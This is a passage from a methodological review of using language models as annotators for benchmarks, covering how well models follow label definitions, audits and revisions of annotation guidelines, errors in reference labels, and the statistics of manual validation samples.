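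They then swapped the definitions of two labels, Assassination and Terrorism. When the examples still used the old labels, the model's F1 against the new mapping was 0.370. When they swapped the labels on the examples too, F1 rose to 0.739. The model could adopt an unusual mapping if the examples matched it, so anyone who revises a guideline should also relabel the examples. HarmThoughts gave Claude both definitions and human-labelled examples, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't show which Claude had relied on.

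### When the model already has a concept of its own

Safety benchmarks often use categories such as "toxic" or "harmful", which appear many times in models' training data. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied how a model's prior understanding of a category affects its labels. They tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, mainly on datasets that define toxicity or hate speech in different ways.

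Researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for dataset difficulty. This check needs no labelled items, but the correlation is moderate and doesn't prove that a closer match causes better labels.

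Adding instructions or examples to the prompt fixed only 34.8% of the errors the models made when given just the name of the task, and only 20.8% of those where the model had reported more than 90% confidence in its answer. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the reference labels rather than the models. A definition of hate speech from another dataset gave slightly higher accuracy than the correct definitions (82.6% against 82.0%), which suggests that some labels may not match their own guideline.

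The same experiments contain good evidence that models do respond to definitions. When Casanova and colleagues supplied another dataset's narrow definition, which covered only attacks on people's race, religion or similar traits, the share of items the models marked as toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With broad definitions, the share was generally too high. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whatever the definition, so a builder who pasted in the wrong one could not tell from the confidence scores.

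### Do these results apply to stronger models?

Swapped definitions create an artificial conflict, since no real guideline calls a threat "aid". A person given such a guideline might also revert to the word's ordinary meaning, but He and colleagues did not give people the same task, so there is no human error rate for comparison. Refusing to answer may be the best response. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 plainly wrong definitions for a logic task, including one that defined "contradiction" as a statement that must be true. GPT-4 pointed out the inconsistency and declined to label the items. Mishra's audit would count those refusals as invalid.

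GPT-4 did answer when Mohammadi and colleagues only swapped the definitions. Its correlation with the reference labels on the logic task dropped from 0.83 to 0.74. If it had followed the swapped definitions throughout, the correlation would have been around zero or below. GPT-4 therefore largely kept to the usual meanings on this familiar task, even though it was far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter models. On posts about mental health, its correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.17.

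Size alone doesn't solve the problem either. Mishra and colleagues ran a smaller version of their audit on Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times the size of Mistral-7B. It followed the reassigned definitions on 24.5% of the protest articles, 24.5% of the violence reports, and none of the 200 platform sentences. In all three cases, it gave the original label more often than the reassigned one.

The newest models do much better when a prompt clearly redefines a word. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) used 1,244 human-written questions of this kind. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. This is strong evidence that some language models can set aside the usual meaning of a word. Mistral-7B's failure rates are not a good basis for predicting how a leading model of late 2026 would behave.

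A single redefinition, though, is much easier to follow than a long guideline with many borderline rules. In Wu and Xiao's questions about real contracts, supplying the contract's own definition fixed only about half of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which a model had drafted. When two other models checked 20 of the contract answers, both supported only 13.

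Missing definitions are a problem even for the strongest models. Wu and Xiao wrote questions about invented businesses that give common words special meanings. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined words wrong, compared with 4.2% of those where words had their usual meaning. If a guideline leaves a special meaning unstated, a better model may apply the ordinary meaning more consistently. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that different models can also fill the same gap differently.

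More realistic tests change the policy but keep the label names. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) measures how often a judge changes its verdict on the same text when a new policy redefines what is unsafe, for example by allowing sexual content. Its hypothesis is that safety training makes some judgments so rigid that the stated policy barely affects them. The share of verdicts that change doesn't by itself show whether the judge followed the new policy, because it includes random changes, so a benchmark builder needs items whose correct label is known under both policies.

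Stable labels are also ambiguous evidence of whether a model applies the guideline. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that labels from Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 changed little when the instructions became more detailed, and that most changes were between closely related labels. The paper treats this as a sign that the models respond sensibly to policy. The same result would equally occur if the models' own idea of each category had determined most of the labels.

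The hunger-strike reports suggest a test that avoids both problems. A benchmark builder can write pairs of items that differ only in the fact that determines the label under the guideline. For example, two traces could contain the same disclaimer, followed by a refusal in one and by harmful instructions in the other. An annotator that follows the HarmThoughts guideline must give the two disclaimers different labels. This test doesn't require swapping names, and it checks the distinction that the benchmark depends on.

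### Splitting a category into questions

A builder can ask the model to show how it reached the label, instead of testing a single overall judgment. In *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pita (2026) proposes a method called grain calibration, which divides a category into yes-or-no questions. The model must support each answer with an exact quotation from the text, and a stated rule combines the answers into a label.

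Pita's example is "care", a category from a theory of moral values. A text belongs in this category only if it presents someone as suffering, treats that suffering as morally relevant and takes a stance towards it. A clinical report of an injury contains many words about harm but takes no moral stance, so it should not get the label. A single prompt that asks whether the text expresses care might still lead to that label, and the answer alone wouldn't show why.

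For the disclaimers in HarmThoughts, the model might be asked whether the sentence warns about harm and whether the trace later supplies the harmful content. If both answers were yes, the label would be Performative Safety, while a warning followed by a refusal would be Risk Acknowledgement. If the model got the label wrong, a reviewer could see from its answers whether it had misread the sentence or overlooked what came later.

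In Pita's version, the combining rule is usually a statistical model that is fitted to human labels and gives each question a weight. Researchers compare these weights with the theory. If the question about moral stance has a weight near zero, the labels probably depend on harm-related vocabulary, and the researchers should revise the questions or the rule. A shortcut that the human labelers share with the language model could still distort the weights, so in Pita's version researchers judge the weights by the theory and not by agreement with people. If a guideline already states its conditions exactly, writing the rule directly would be simpler.

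There is little evidence so far that the method works. Pita's paper contains no original data, and a full demonstration is still to come. The studies it cites mostly show that the problem exists. In one, a model applied the label "authority" 96% more often than people did, then 38% less often once the prompt included worked examples. The closest support for the method comes from a study of speed dating, where splitting the task into parts roughly doubled the variance that a model's predictions explained. But the model in that study was predicting attraction rather than applying a guideline.

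Quotations are also limited evidence that the model applied the guideline. It can pick a label first and then find a quotation to fit, and it can answer each small question by matching words, just as it might have answered the large one. But a reviewer can check the quotations. If the model labels a trace as later supplying harmful instructions, the reviewer can see whether the quoted passage contains them.

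## When a label violates the guideline, is the model, the guideline or the reference label at fault?

When a model's label differs from the reference label, the model is often at fault, as builders usually assume, but the guideline may be unclear, or the person who supplied the reference label may have misapplied it. The right fix depends on the cause, because a better model won't clarify a vague definition, and rewriting a sound definition to match a wrong reference label makes the guideline worse.

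### What violations look like

The easiest violation to catch is a label outside the permitted set. For example, when a party platform promised permanent residency for new spouses, Mistral-7B made up a label for that promise. Halterman and Keith found invented labels or several labels at once in 45% of 62 sampled answers about party platforms, but in at most 2% of the answers in their samples of news reports. A short program can catch both errors by comparing each answer with the list of permitted labels.

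A label that breaks an exclusion rule can be harder to spot, because it may still be on the list of allowed labels. The guideline for party platforms excludes education from welfare, but for the sentence about education funding, Mistral-7B gave welfare first and education as an alternative. A program would catch that answer because it contains two labels. If the model had answered only "welfare", the program would have accepted it, and only someone who knew about the exclusion would have noticed the violation.

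Some benchmarks also ask the annotator to mark the span of text that a label applies to. The guideline for the NCBI Disease Corpus, a collection of medical abstracts, treats "Saethre-Chotzen, Crouzon, and Pfeiffer syndromes" as a single mention of several diseases. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o marked only "Pfeiffer syndromes", and this wrong boundary led it to mislabel the mention as one specific disease.

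Many guidelines include a fallback label for items that fit no other label, and a model may overuse it. In a dataset of national leaders' statements about European summits, Llama-3.3-70B gave the fallback label, Descriptive, to 70 of 172 statements. Human annotators had labelled 29 of those 70 as claiming credit, sharing credit or shifting blame.

Finally, a model may add content that the text doesn't support. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) gives the example of a product review that begins "It arrived so fast". LLM annotators said the reviewer was praising "delivery" or "arrival". That is a sensible reading, but the guideline allowed only words from the review.

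### A bias benchmark with invented content

Unsupported content was the main problem in an early attempt to build a benchmark with a language model. In *GPT is Not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) used surveys in which LGBTQ+ and Jewish respondents described stereotypes about their communities. The annotator had to extract each stereotype as a short phrase, which a template then turned into pairs of sentences, such as "All Jews are greedy" and "All Christians are greedy". A tested model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, so an unbiased model would score 50.

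People had already extracted the phrases by hand. Felkner and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo do the same job, and even ran it once for each phrase that people had found in a response, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. They then sorted its phrases into five groups. These are the results for the LGBTQ+ survey:

| Outcome | Share of phrases |
|---|---|
| Correct | 38.1% |
| Right meaning, but the grammar needs fixing | 21.6% |
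| Opposite of what the respondent reported | 6.1% |
| Not in the response at all | 31.3% |
| Other errors | about 3% |

Some respondents reported that men catcalled lesbians, but the model's phrases produced the sentence "Lesbians catcall others". On the Jewish survey, the model shortened the stereotype that Jews control the US government to "Jews control". Fewer than half of the phrases from that survey were correct, nearly 20% were not in the responses, and 3.4% were the opposite of what respondents had said.

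Many of the invented phrases were real stereotypes, such as "are greedy", that the model repeated across responses. They were invalid because this benchmark was supposed to record what the respondents had reported, though they would be reasonable entries in some other bias benchmark. Felkner and colleagues suspect that some of the correct phrases were also stock answers that happened to be right.

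The models tested scored differently on the two versions of each benchmark. Scores on the human version explained only 14% of the variation in scores on the GPT version for the LGBTQ+ benchmark, and 73% for the Jewish one. Felkner and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5-Turbo was unfit for the job. That model is long obsolete, so its error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The sorting is still useful, and it leaves little doubt that the model was at fault, because no wording in a guideline would make a victim of catcalling into a perpetrator.

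### Reference labels are sometimes the mistake

In other disagreements, either the model or the reference label can be wrong. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) reports on 104 biomedical labels that a model assigned but the reference set lacked. In 57% of cases, the model had gone beyond the evidence, for example by turning a partial cue into a claim about a whole biological process. But in 17%, the passage supported the model's label, and the human annotators had missed it.

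*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) found on review that the original annotators were at fault in 10 of 35 apparent errors by o3-mini and 13 of 31 by GPT-4o. Halterman and Keith disagreed with the reference label in 4% to 10% of the items they sampled from their three datasets. In a few more items, the text was damaged or lacked context an annotator would need.

A reviewer looking for excuses for the model can find plenty, so it helps to fix the criteria in advance. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) describes a review of all 103 sentences, out of 1,975, on which a model and the reference labels disagreed about whether a radiology report described change over time. The review used a strict criterion: a case counts as an inconsistency in the reference labels only if similar expressions have different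 labels elsewhere in the set and the sentence does not explicitly refer to an earlier scan or state.

Reading only the items where the model and the reference label disagree introduces a bias, because nobody rereads an item on which the model and the original annotator made the same mistake. A builder who corrects reference labels only where the model disagreed will remove errors that counted against the model but keep those that counted in its favour.

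*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) describes a statistical method for labels that form a scale. People label a small set of items whose correct labels are known. Where they make the same type of error as the model, the method attributes part of the model's error to the difficulty of the task and the rest to the model. It treats a label one step from the correct one as a boundary problem, and a label two or more steps away as a misunderstanding of the concept. A builder can use this to estimate the share of each kind of error, but not to identify which sentence of the guideline needs rewriting.

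### An audit of the guideline

Yuehong Cassandra Tai and Qunhua Li set out a way to find that sentence in *When F1 Is Not Enough*. Their audit has five steps:

1. Have the model label a development set that people have already labelled, and calculate precision, recall and F1 for each label. Pick out the label with the lowest F1, if it is clearly below the next lowest, and the label with the largest gap between precision and recall, if chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.
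2. Tabulate which labels the model confuses with the ones picked out.
3. For each major confusion, read five of the affected documents alongside the guideline, or up to ten if the cause is still unclear, and decide what is at fault.
4. Rewrite an entry only if the same faulty clause explains most of the documents read. Make one revision at a time.
5. Test every version on held-out documents, which played no part in the diagnosis. These results may not change the planned revisions.

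The third step allows four verdicts:

| Verdict | What the reviewer finds | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The guideline clearly supports the reference label | Leave the guideline alone and improve the model or prompt |
| Reference-label problem | The guideline clearly supports the model's label, or similar documents have different reference labels | Leave the guideline alone and re-examine the labels |
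| Guideline defect | The wording is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but the existing definition shows what it should say | Rewrite the wording |
| Missing substantive rule | Only a new decision about what the category covers would settle the case | Ask experts in the subject |

The last two verdicts can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a reasoning trace gives a disclaimer, then vague instructions that would hardly help anyone cause harm. If the guideline's definition of harmful content already requires usable detail, the entry for disclaimers just needs to repeat that requirement. If the guideline doesn't specify how much detail makes content harmful, rewriting the entry would change what the benchmark measures, and the person editing the wording shouldn't make that decision alone.

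The held-out set has to be large enough to show an improvement. If a revision corrects d of the n documents with a given label and introduces no errors, recall rises by d/n with a standard error of about √d/n, so the rise is about √d standard errors. A conventional test with an 80% chance of detecting the change needs a rise of about 2.8 standard errors, so d must be about 8. If the faulty clause affects 8% of the documents with that label, the builder needs about 100 of them, or more if the revision also introduces errors.

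### "Other" and "Assassination"

Tai and Li tried the audit on the guideline for political violence in Pakistan, with Llama-3.3-70B as the annotator. Other had the lowest F1 of the 12 labels, at 0.404 on the 573 development documents. The model gave that label to only 42% of the documents that people had labelled Other. It put 30% of these documents under Assassination and 12% under Terrorism. It also labelled some riots and assassinations as Other.

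The guideline defined Other mainly by exclusion, as the label for events that are "not easily categorized" or fit no other category, which gave the model almost no positive reason to choose it. The entry for Assassination, by contrast, was too broad. Its definition required deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended the label to any case where "a body is found with bullet wounds or other marks of violence". A report of such a body could therefore count as an assassination even if nothing suggested that the killer had deliberately targeted the victim.

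Tai and Li first gave Other two conditions of its own. It now applies when a report says too little about the attacker and the target, or when the event is outside every other category, such as an accident with unexploded ordnance. They then added the missing condition to Assassination, so that a body with signs of violence counts only if the report shows that somebody deliberately targeted the victim. These are the F1 scores on 1,045 held-out documents:

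| Label | Original guideline | Other revised | Other and Assassination revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.779 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| Average of all 12 labels | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.734 |

The gain for Other is 0.106, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.031 to 0.185. Riot improved too, although nobody had edited its entry, because the old wording of Other had led the model to label riots as Other. The gain for Assassination could be chance. The average barely moved, partly because recall for government attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

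There is good evidence that the new wording itself caused the improvement. When Tai and Li replaced the label names with codes, F1 for Other on the development set still rose, from 0.235 to 0.416. Fine-tuning had not solved this problem. Halterman and Keith's fine-tuned Mistral-7B had a higher weighted F1 on the whole development set than Llama with the revised guideline (0.784 against 0.748), but its F1 for Other was only 0.232, against Llama's 0.569.

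### A label that nobody should rewrite yet

The audit also flagged government attacks on civilians, where the model had a precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.46 on the development set. Tai and Li blamed the reference labels and did not change the guideline. They list six reports, none mentioning a casualty, of security forces destroying the hideouts or houses of suspected militants or outlaws. Human annotators had labelled three of them as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on armed groups. The model labelled all six as attacks on armed groups, so three of its labels were counted as wrong.

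The labels on the six reports may not be as inconsistent as they look, though. All three reports that people labelled as attacks on armed groups describe air strikes, and the other three describe police or troops destroying buildings, apparently on the ground. The original annotators may have treated air strikes as combat and demolition as an attack on property. Six selected examples can't establish this, but if it is true, the fault is an unwritten rule, and relabelling the reports to match one another would erase a distinction the annotators meant to make. Either way, a model's low recall on this label is poor evidence that it can't do the task.

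Unwritten rules are probably common. In Tai and Li's other case, the guideline for leaders' statements about European summits, the original annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent annotators who had only the published guideline reached about 0.43. A language model is in the same position as the independent annotators, because it hasn't had the annotator training either.

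### A revision that helped one model and hurt another

The summit guideline contradicted itself about statements that something "must" or "should" happen. One clause put them under Descriptive, while another allowed a statement about the future to give somebody credit. Tai and Li made the label depend on whether the statement credits a specific actor. With Llama, held-out F1 for Credit-sharing rose from 0.589 to 0.653, and F1 for Descriptive fell from 0.623 to 0.605.

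They then repeated the audit with another model, Gemma-4-31B. On political violence, both models were weakest on Other, and the revisions written for Llama also raised Gemma's held-out F1 for Other by 0.052. On the summit statements, the revision that had improved Llama's labels did not improve Gemma's held-out scores. Gemma's main errors were on statements in which leaders credited both their own government and the EU for the same outcome, which it tended to label as claiming credit.

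Tai and Li wrote a new clause for Gemma, under which joint credit counts as Credit-sharing, and it raised Gemma's F1 on that label by 0.044. But when they gave Llama the same clause, its F1 fell by 0.029 on Credit-sharing and by 0.054 on Credit-claiming. Llama did not have the tendency that the clause was meant to correct in Gemma, and it applied the clause too broadly.

The original guideline didn't say how to label joint credit, so this clause arguably adds a new rule instead of clarifying an existing one. That may be why the models reacted so differently. Whatever the reason, a builder who switches to a new annotator model has to retest the revised guideline, even if its wording hasn't changed.

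### Can the model revise the guideline itself?

Tai and Li rely on people to read the documents and decide what is wrong. Two studies of biomedical text use a model for much of this work. In the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o the NCBI Disease guideline and five sample documents. GPT-4o labelled the documents, compared its labels with the reference labels, wrote a report on the differences and revised the guideline. In another version, a human expert used the report to revise the guideline. The scores below are F1, and an answer counts as correct only if both the span and the category are right.

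| Instructions | All mentions | Modifiers | Composite mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Original guideline | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Guideline revised by GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Guideline revised by a human expert | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The expert's revision scored best overall and more than doubled the score on modifiers, which are disease names that describe another noun, as in "breast cancer families". But it left almost no correct labels for composite mentions, which name several diseases at once. Composite mentions are rare, so this barely lowered the overall score.

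In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) automated the process further and tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek on three biomedical datasets. A program finds the most frequent type of disagreement in ten documents. The model explains the disagreement, turns the explanation into a rule with an exception, and adds the rule to the guideline. The cycle repeats until F1 on the ten documents reaches 0.9 or stops improving.

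Supplying the original guideline raised GPT-5's F1 on NCBI Disease from 0.46 to 0.73. Revising the guideline mostly added only 0.01 to 0.03 on 100 separate documents. These gains were statistically significant for Gemini on all three datasets, for GPT-5 on one and for DeepSeek on none.

One of the new rules fixed most errors of one type but introduced a new error. GPT-5 had been missing conditions that appear in lists, such as "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". After it added a rule to label each condition in such a list, its misses of this type fell from seven to one. But it then began to label "copper accumulation" in a description of Wilson's disease as a disease, although it had correctly left the phrase unlabelled before.

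This procedure also cannot identify wrong reference labels. It treats every disagreement as a reason to revise the guideline, and with ten documents, a few wrong labels could easily lead to a wrong rule.

Experts may be more useful when they judge difficult cases than when they edit a model's proposals. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, started from an early guideline with 29 labels for what tutors do in mathematics lessons. Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 tutor utterances, and the researchers measured how much the models disagreed on each:

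D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here p_c is the share of the models that chose label c, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six agree and 1 if all six differ. An even split between two labels gives 1 / log₂ 6, or about 0.39.

A model then revised the guideline with different kinds of help from two experts. The same six models applied each version to 4,032 utterances that the experts had labelled, and the researchers combined their answers:

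| Guideline | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% |
| Revised by a model, with experts editing 12 entries | 53.7% |
| Revised using experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% |
| Revised using experts' labels and reasons for 120 disputed utterances | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

The model alone could detect that a boundary was unclear, but it couldn't determine which side the experts would choose. The experts' 120 labels with reasons supplied that information and took each expert about three hours. But the experts had already spent six months on the project, so three hours of labeling by newcomers would probably be less useful. He and colleagues also studied only one project, and disagreement between models can't reveal an error that all six models share.

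### Why higher F1 does not prove higher validity

All these scores measure agreement with the reference labels, so a revision to the guideline can raise F1 by making the model reproduce mistakes in those labels. The NCBI Disease labels mark "APC" as a disease name even where it refers to a gene. Kim and colleagues think that experts labelling the same abstracts today would probably call it a gene. Instructing the model to label it as a disease would improve the score but make the annotations worse by current standards.

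A model can also score lower with a better guideline. In the tutoring project, the experts didn't revisit a label once they had agreed on it, even if they later changed the guideline. Some reference labels may therefore follow rules that the final guideline replaced, and a model that correctly applied the final guideline would be marked wrong on them. This could explain part of the gap between 57.8% and 64.9%, though nobody has measured how much.

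Even the successful revision of Other left a contradiction. The new entry classifies the deliberate killing of a specifically targeted person as an assassination, not as Other. But Tai and Li kept the old examples, and Halterman and Keith's version of the guideline illustrates Other with a man who shot at his wife and killed his brother because he believed they were having an affair. That looks like an assassination under the new wording. It is also doubtful whether a family killing should count as an assassination in a dataset about political violence, and the F1 of 0.535 doesn't measure whether it should.

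Tai and Li claim only that their revisions help a model reproduce the reference labels. As a stronger test, they suggest having people outside the project independently apply the old and new guidelines. If the new wording makes these people agree with each other more often, it is probably clearer, not just better suited to one model. They could still agree on a definition that misses what the benchmark is meant to measure, so Tai and Li leave the final decision about what a category means to subject experts.

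## What does a manual check without editing show?

When a language model is a benchmark's only annotator, most of its labels can't be compared with human labels. People can still judge a sample of the labels directly by deciding whether the guideline permits each one. If they report how many were valid but don't change any, the check is a validation without editing.

### The procedure

1. Finish labelling the dataset with one model, one prompt and one version of the guideline.
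2. Draw a random sample of the labels.
3. Show a reviewer each sampled item with its label, its context and the guideline. The reviewer judges the label valid or invalid.
4. If the label is invalid, record the reason, such as the clause it violates.
5. Leave the label unchanged, and report the share of valid labels.

For a disclaimer in HarmThoughts, the context has to include the rest of the trace, because the right label depends on what follows.

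*LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) presents software that includes much of this procedure. In the demonstration, GPT-4o listed what the characters in *The Simpsons Movie* do and which traits their actions suggest. The program then showed a reviewer 100 random annotations beside the script. The reviewer rated 95 correct, 4 questionable and 1 incorrect.

Reviewers have to judge the sampled labels exactly as the model left them, because the sample represents all the labels that nobody reads. Correcting the sample afterwards doesn't affect the error estimate if the original verdicts are on record, but it barely improves the dataset. If 16 of 200 sampled labels are wrong and the dataset has 10,000 labels, fixing those 16 would leave about 780 wrong labels in the rest.

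The check is also quick. For *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two people each judged the labels on 500 Luxembourgish sentences in six hours, or about 43 seconds per sentence. At that pace, 200 labels take about two and a half hours, while all 56,931 sentences of HarmThoughts would take one person about 680 hours. Judging an existing label is faster than choosing one. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators needed about 50% more time when they labelled texts without seeing the model's labels. But seeing the model's label can bias the reviewer towards it.

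If a dataset is small, sampling may be unnecessary. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) describes a review of all 257 papers that a model had tagged by topic. The researchers corrected wrong tags, recorded their reasons, and looked for tags the model had left out.

Recording reasons takes a little longer, but it can show where the errors are, which an agreement rate alone does not. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a model marked whether medical texts gave a patient a sensitive diagnosis, and a person labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's answers. They agreed on 85%. However, 19 of the model's 51 positive labels were wrong, and in 15 of those 19 the model had cited only symptoms as evidence. A person therefore read every positive label based only on symptoms, and 890 of the 1,084 such labels on generated texts were wrong.

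### How much 200 labels can establish

Suppose reviewers accept 184 of 200 randomly chosen labels, which is 92%. Another sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the result needs an interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice because it behaves sensibly when the rate is near 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.92 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 87.4% to 95.0%. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, that means between about 500 and 1,260 are wrong.

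Builders who need a narrower range can plan for it. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) gives the usual formula for the sample size:

n₀ = z² p(1 − p) / m², and n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N)

The margin of error is m, and N is the size of the dataset. A builder who expects 92% and has 10,000 labels needs to check about 660 of them for a margin of two percentage points, or about 2,200 for a margin of one point.

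These intervals account only for sampling error. They are calculated as if every verdict were right, but reviewers also make mistakes. If 88% of the labels are valid and the reviewers wrongly accept a third of the invalid ones, they will report 92%, and a larger sample will not correct the error. The two people who judged the Luxembourgish sentences agreed on 414 of 500, so at least one of them was wrong on many of the other 86, unless the instructions left room for both answers.

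The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts also affects the share of labels counted as correct. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) counts a label as correct only if both reviewers accept it. If two reviewers both accept 178 of 200 labels, both reject 10 and disagree on 12, the rate is 89% under this rule, but 95% if one acceptance is enough.

A random sample may also contain too few examples of rare labels. Kakkar and colleagues report that only 8.5% of the sentences in HarmThoughts have one of the three safety-preserving labels. A random sample of 200 would contain about 17 such sentences, far too few to judge any of the three labels. Stratifying the sample, which means drawing a set number from each label, solves this. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025) used a stratified sample of 200 records, which three experts labelled without seeing the model's answers.

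A stratified sample needs weights to estimate the acceptance rate for the whole dataset. If reviewers checked 100 harmful, 100 safety-preserving and 100 neutral labels in HarmThoughts and accepted 95, 70 and 90, the plain average would be 85%. Weighted by each group's share of the dataset (68.9%, 8.5% and 22.6%), the rate would be about 92%. The 70% is worth reporting alongside the weighted rate because safety-preserving labels may matter most in a safety benchmark.

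### What the model failed to mark

Many annotators mark only the items that have a given property, and reviewers then sample from the marked items. For example, 100 of 1,000 items might have the property, and the model might mark 60 items, 57 of them correctly.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: positive | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Model: negative | 43 | 897 | 940 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

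Reviewers who check only the positive labels will accept 95% of them, even though the model missed 43 of the 100 items that are actually positive, a recall of 57%. Checking the negative labels too still gives a figure of about 95%, because 954 of all 1,000 labels are correct. Neither figure shows how many positives the model missed, so reviewers also have to calculate recall.

How well a manual check can find missed cases depends on the form of the labels. Every sentence in HarmThoughts has exactly one label, so if the model misses a case of Performative Safety, it must have given that sentence another label, which a reviewer can reject. If an annotator lists only the cases it finds, a missed case has no label, so a reviewer who samples the labels can't find it.

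Rosenbusch warns that his acceptance rate does not account for such omissions, and his second demonstration suggests there can be many of them. A model annotated *Pride and Prejudice* twice, producing 578 annotations when given whole chapters and 1,981 when given passages of about two pages. A reviewer checked 50 from each set and found no clear difference in accuracy. Some of the extra annotations may divide the same behaviour more finely, but the chapter version probably also missed a lot.

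Safety labels seem especially prone to this. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, people labelled 46 posts as hateful, and the LLM annotators missed 79.9% of them on average. They also missed 75.0% of the 35 sarcastic posts. Checking only the posts that a model had marked hateful would not have found the hateful posts it missed.

To measure how many positives the model missed, reviewers have to read a sample of the items it rejected. If the dataset above were ten times as large, it would have 9,400 negative labels, and a sample of 200 would contain about 9 missed positives. The Wilson interval for 9 in 200 is 2.4% to 8.3%, or roughly 225 to 780 misses in all. Recall could then be anywhere from 42% to 72%. That range is wide, but much more informative than an acceptance rate of 95%.

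A sample of negative labels shows what share of them are wrong. This is easy to confuse with the false-negative rate, which is the share of positives that the model missed. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had three models pick out papers on long-form text generation that include human evaluation. They then read 50 of the papers that the models had rejected for having none and found that 3 did have it. They call this a false-negative rate of about 6%, but it is the share of rejected papers that the models should have kept. The two rates happen to be similar here because relevant papers were common. In the example above, 4.6% of the negative labels are wrong, but the model misses 43% of the positives.

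Recall is harder to check when positives are rare. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of what facts language models know, used an LLM judge to decide whether answers were correct. For one type of question, the judge accepted 2,887 answers that did not match the reference exactly. People checked a sample of 135 of these and found 129 correct. Together with the exact matches, that makes about 3,430 correct answers. The judge rejected another 311,324 answers. If 1% of those rejections were wrong, it missed about 3,100 correct answers, nearly as many as it found. The researchers' checks suggest that the judge's recall was close to 100%. But when a sample of n rejections contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks.

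Checking the items a model rejected as well as those it accepted can sometimes change the conclusion about its labels. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), a model judged whether predicted research ideas matched published papers. Eight annotators who could not see its judgements labelled 340 pairs, including some that it had rejected. The model's precision was 0.456 and its recall was 0.043. However, the annotators barely agreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa 0.135), so it is doubtful whether any set of labels for this task should be treated as the standard.

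Reading the rejected items may not be enough if the reviewer only asks whether anything is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that models checking clinical notes did little better than chance at detecting omissions. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The paper cites a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share this weakness. Listing what the labels should cover before looking at them is still sensible.

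### Valid labels that people did not give

Judging a model's labels directly can lead to very different conclusions from comparing them with human labels. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) did both in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. Their annotators marked and categorised passages of text in three tasks: finding errors in short texts written from data (such as weather forecasts), finding errors in translations, and finding propaganda techniques in news articles. The researchers left translation out of the direct check because they didn't know most of the languages well enough. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini.

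The researchers judged 216 of the models' annotations without knowing which model had made them, and found 49.5% correct. They then judged 108 annotations by crowd workers in the same way and found 45.3% correct. The first figure covers both of the remaining tasks and the second only the texts written from data, where the fair comparison is this one:

| Verdict | Models | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
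| Correct | 52 | 49 |
| Partially correct | 14 | 4 |
| Wrong category | 13 | 17 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 31 |
| Undecidable | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 108 | 108 |

The difference between 52 and 49 could easily be due to chance. The crowd workers had passed a qualification test, so a benchmark builder who used their annotations as reference labels would have had no obvious sign that the labels were poor.

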